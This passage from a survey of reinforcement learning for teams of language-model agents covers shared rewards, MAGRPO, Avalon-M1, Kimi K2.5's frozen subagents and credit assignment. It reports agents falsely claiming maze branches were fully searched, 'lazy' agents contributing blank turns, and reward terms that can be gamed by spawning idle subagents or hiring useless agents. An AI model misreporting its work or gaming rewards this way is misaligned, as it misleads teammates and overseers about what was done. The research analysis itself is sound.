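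The demonstrations may be the more important reason. Both versions started from a policy that already sent useful messages and succeeded 85% of the time, and training raised each version's success rate by only about five points. With the team reward, the agents kept the two message templates from the demonstrations, and their messaging habits hardly changed. Individual rewards were evidently enough to preserve good communication in this task, but the experiment does not show whether they could have created it. Without demonstrations, even the team reward did no better than solo training.

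In the maze, at most one agent in a team reaches the exit, so the best result equals the sum of the agents' results and is four times their mean. All three objectives would therefore give the same advantages after normalisation, and the choice among them could have mattered only in the number task.

Messages helped less than the 19-point gap between the first and third rows suggests. The team without messages did 10 points worse than four solo agents, which did not communicate either. Every agent saw the doors in the same order, and agents in the silent team tended to start with the first door, while the solo agents spread their first moves almost evenly over the three. The silent team had started from demonstrations in which messages divided up the search, so it probably never learned another way to spread out. Teams with messages scored 9.4 points higher than solo agents, but this difference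 was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Agents sometimes falsely reported a branch as fully searched when they had seen at most half of it, and 13% of those branches contained the exit. Teams in which someone read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams. A false report gets a positive advantage whenever the team finds the exit anyway, so the team reward discourages false reports only through the failures they cause.

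### Larger teams and the limits of the evidence

Jha and colleagues tested the same policies with up to 16 agents, without further training. In the number task, teams trained on the team reward still solved at least 84.9% of problems with six agents and about 55% with eight. With eight agents, teams trained by imitation solved about 2%, and teams trained on individual rewards solved none. With twelve, teams trained on the team reward outscored both by 18 points. With sixteen, teams did poorly whichever method they were trained with.

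Larger teams need more reliable communication, because one agent has to receive every other agent's number. If each transfer independently succeeds 95% of the time, that agent gets all the numbers 86% of the time in a team of four but only 46% of the time in a team of sixteen.

In the maze, adding agents makes the task easier even if they work alone, so the table shows the communicating team's gain, in percentage points, over the same number of solo agents.

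| Agents | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the team policy | −8.3 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 0.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |

The gain was largest with four to six agents and disappeared with eight or more, because with that many, solo agents nearly always found the exit. The gain with six agents remained significant after correction.

The main weakness of these results is that the researchers trained each version only once. The six repetitions changed only the random seeds used for testing, so the significance tests do not measure variation between training runs. That variation is unlikely to explain a gap of 80 points, but it could easily explain a gap of 5 or 10. The study also covers only two tasks and two small models.

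Larger models can fail to pool what they know, too. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a test in which four agents with different pieces of information had to tell a pilot where to land. Kimi K3.1 Pro used its own information to rule out one landing zone, then accepted a teammate's suggestion of another, where the runway was flooded, without asking what the crew there had reported. The model failed all six runs, although it chose correctly when it had all the facts. The test did not involve training, so it can't show whether a team reward would fix the problem.

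### MAGRPO

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of language models on a joint reward. Their method, MAGRPO, differs from s3 in several ways. Each agent has its own weights, and the agents write their responses at the same time in fixed turns. With $G$ attempts at a task, every agent's response at turn $t$ of attempt $g$ gets the advantage

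$$A_t^{(g)} = R_t^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G} \sum_{k=1}^{G} R_t^{(k)},$$

where $R_t^{(g)}$ is the sum of the joint rewards from turn $t$ onwards. There is no division by the standard deviation, so problems on which attempts earn similar rewards get no extra weight.

In the coding experiments, one agent wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function, without seeing each other's work. The joint reward depended on the code's structure and syntax and the share of tests it passed, with a bonus if the main function used the helper properly. In a two-turn version, the agents received automatic error reports after the first turn. The table compares two 3-billion-parameter models with a single 7-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and on CoopHumanEval, which the researchers chose because its problems are easy to split between two agents.

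| System | HumanEval, tests passed | CoopHumanEval, tests passed | CoopHumanEval, cooperation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single 7B model, trained | 65.6% | 66.7% | – |
| Two 3B models, untrained | 42.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| MAGRPO, two turns with error reports | 68.4% | 75.0% | 86.3% |

After training on the joint reward, the pairs passed far more tests. The single model got no error reports, so the one-turn result is the fairer comparison. In that comparison, the pair did slightly worse than the single model on HumanEval and slightly better on CoopHumanEval, where there was more work to divide.

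The agents in the one-turn version could not send messages, so they learned to anticipate each other. The main agent sometimes added backup code in case the helper function failed. Liu and colleagues report no comparison with individual rewards in the main paper. The experiments therefore show that a joint reward can train agents to do complementary work, but not how much of the result came from sharing the reward.

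They also trained pairs to write summaries and introductions. On summaries of Reddit posts, the trained pair scored 94.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 36.7% for a single untrained model. That reward measured text lengths, shared vocabulary and the use of transition words, so a higher score may not mean better writing.

### Avalon-M1 and a summed reward

Avalon-M1, another 2026 system, applies a collective reward to a much larger model of 120 billion parameters. According to Jha and colleagues, a "CEO" agent writes job descriptions, hires up to eight specialists and can dismiss them, and all the agents learn from one collective advantage. The agents exchange messages and files, and each can read a teammate's full record of work.

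Avalon-M1 sums rewards over all its agents, which affects hiring because the team's size is itself a decision. If each agent in a successful team receives a reward of 1, the total is 3 for a team of three and 8 for a team of eight, while the mean is 1 for both. The sum therefore favours hiring more agents even if the extra ones contribute nothing. Avalon-M1 also encourages hiring by penalising teams that hire fewer agents than their budget allows. These incentives may stop the CEO from doing everything itself, but they make the number of agents a poor sign of useful teamwork.

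It is unclear how much Avalon-M1 gained from working as a team. Jha and colleagues report that its developers did not train a single agent on the same tasks. Given the same number of tokens, a single agent that thought for longer achieved about three fifths of the gain. Avalon-M1 was also trained on another model's transcripts before reinforcement learning, and the results don't separate the effects of the two stages.

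### Training only the orchestrator

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained only one agent in the team, so it didn't have to divide credit among agents. Its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), named after the model, describes an orchestrator that splits a task into parts and hands them to subagents working in parallel. The subagents are earlier versions of the model with fixed weights. Training computes the gradient only from the orchestrator's tokens and treats the subagents' answers as observations.

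The report gives two reasons for this choice. Whether the final answer is correct does not show which subagents did their jobs, so a team reward would often reinforce or discourage the wrong behaviour. Training all the agents together can also be unstable, since each has to adapt to others that keep changing.

When the subagents are fixed, training the orchestrator is an ordinary single-agent problem. The subagents already understand its instructions, and the way they respond doesn't change during training. Random variation in the subagents' results still adds noise to the orchestrator's reward. More importantly, the subagents can't learn what to report back, so training improves only the orchestrator's messages to them.

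The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first part of the reward is for creating subagents, because without it training could settle on the orchestrator doing all the work alone, which the report calls serial collapse. But an orchestrator could earn this reward by creating subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards finished subtasks. The last part measures how well the system solved the task. The weights on the first two parts fall to zero during training, which leaves task performance as the final objective.

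The report measures the time a task takes in critical steps. At each stage it counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t} \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right).$$

If the orchestrator takes one step and starts three subagents that need 4, 6 and 20 steps, the stage counts as 21 critical steps, although the agents take 31 in total. Splitting the longest job equally between two subagents would reduce the count to 11, while adding a fourth subagent with a short job would not change it. A limit on critical steps therefore encourages the orchestrator to divide work evenly.

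On broad search tasks, the system scored 79.0% on item-level F1, a measure of accuracy, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and it finished up to 4.5 times faster. This comparison does not show whether freezing the subagents was better than training them. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page for the version that runs on the newer Kimi K3, still describes the subagents as frozen.

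*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) compared training a main agent and its subagents together with training only the main agent. It used research tasks that require tools and a variant of GRPO that assigns credit at both levels. Training all the agents worked better than training only the main agent, which worked better than using a single agent. Joint training is therefore feasible, at least in that system. Freezing the subagents simplifies credit assignment but may reduce performance.

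### Lazy language models

Language models can also become lazy agents like those Sunehag and colleagues found in gridworlds. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns on a mathematics problem. Both agents use the same weights with different instructions, and every turn gets the same advantage, computed from the final result. After training, the reasoning agent often wrote nothing or repeated the plan, leaving the planner to do almost all the work.

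The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one turn and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent's influence fell sharply during training. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Instructions that discouraged trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent remained less influential than before training. The accuracy differences amount to a few problems out of 500, so the change in influence is better evidence of laziness than the change in accuracy.

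Zhang, Li and colleagues trace the problem to a factor in the training objective that divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the attempt. If two successful attempts each have an advantage of 1, but one takes two turns and the other takes six, each turn gets a weight of 0.5 in the short attempt and 0.17 in the long one. Training therefore reinforces the short success more strongly, and attempts with a lazy agent tend to be short.

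This explanation is incomplete. The paper states that short failures get a smaller penalty as well, but the same factor makes their penalty larger, −0.5 per turn against −0.17. If short and long attempts succeed equally often, the two effects cancel on average. The factor can strengthen a preference for short attempts that already succeed more often, but it does not create one. Removing it reduced laziness in the paper's experiments without eliminating it. (The s3 loss contains a similar factor, since it divides by the number of tokens a team wrote.)

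Giving every turn equal credit probably contributes too. If the planner solves the problem alone, the reasoning agent's blank reply gets the same positive advantage as the planner's work. The team-relative advantage shares this weakness, although a blank reply loses its advantage once teams with two active agents succeed more often.

The researchers address this by giving each turn extra credit for its influence on the next one. They remove the turn from the conversation and measure how much the probability of the following turn changes. A single measurement depends heavily on the exact wording, so they average over turns with similar meanings from other attempts at the problem. They say this was inspired by Shapley values, which divide a group's earnings by averaging what each member adds to every possible subgroup. As with the influence rewards for smaller agents, a turn can have a large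 influence by misleading its reader, so the final result is still needed to judge whether the influence was useful.

### Credit for each agent and turn

Comparing whole teams is simple when all members have the same job, as in s3. If one agent plans and another writes code, their prompts differ, and each agent's prompt also changes from turn to turn. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) argues that standard GRPO comparisons don't work in this case, because they assume all the responses in a group answer the same prompt. Its method, AT-GRPO, forms a separate group for each agent and turn, so it compares a planner's first response only with other first responses by the planner.

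In *Stronger-MAS*, accuracy on planning tasks rose from 14–47% with single-agent reinforcement learning to 96.0–99.5%. The average gains were 3.9 to 7.6 points on coding and 9.0 to 17.9 points on mathematics. These figures compare a trained team with a trained single agent, so they include the benefits of both teamwork and the grouping. The paper also found that whether agents should share weights or specialise depends on the task.

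Training can also rescale each agent's advantages separately. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes a method that does this because unmodified GRPO was unstable with several agents. With a common scale, an agent whose advantages vary much more than another's dominates the updates. Rescaling them separately restored convergence.

None of this removes the noise that teammates add to a shared reward, and methods that rely on sampled returns need many attempts to average it out. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* cites this high variance as a reason to return to learned critics for teams of language models. But it is hard for a critic to estimate values for long conversations, which is why Liu and colleagues used group averages instead.
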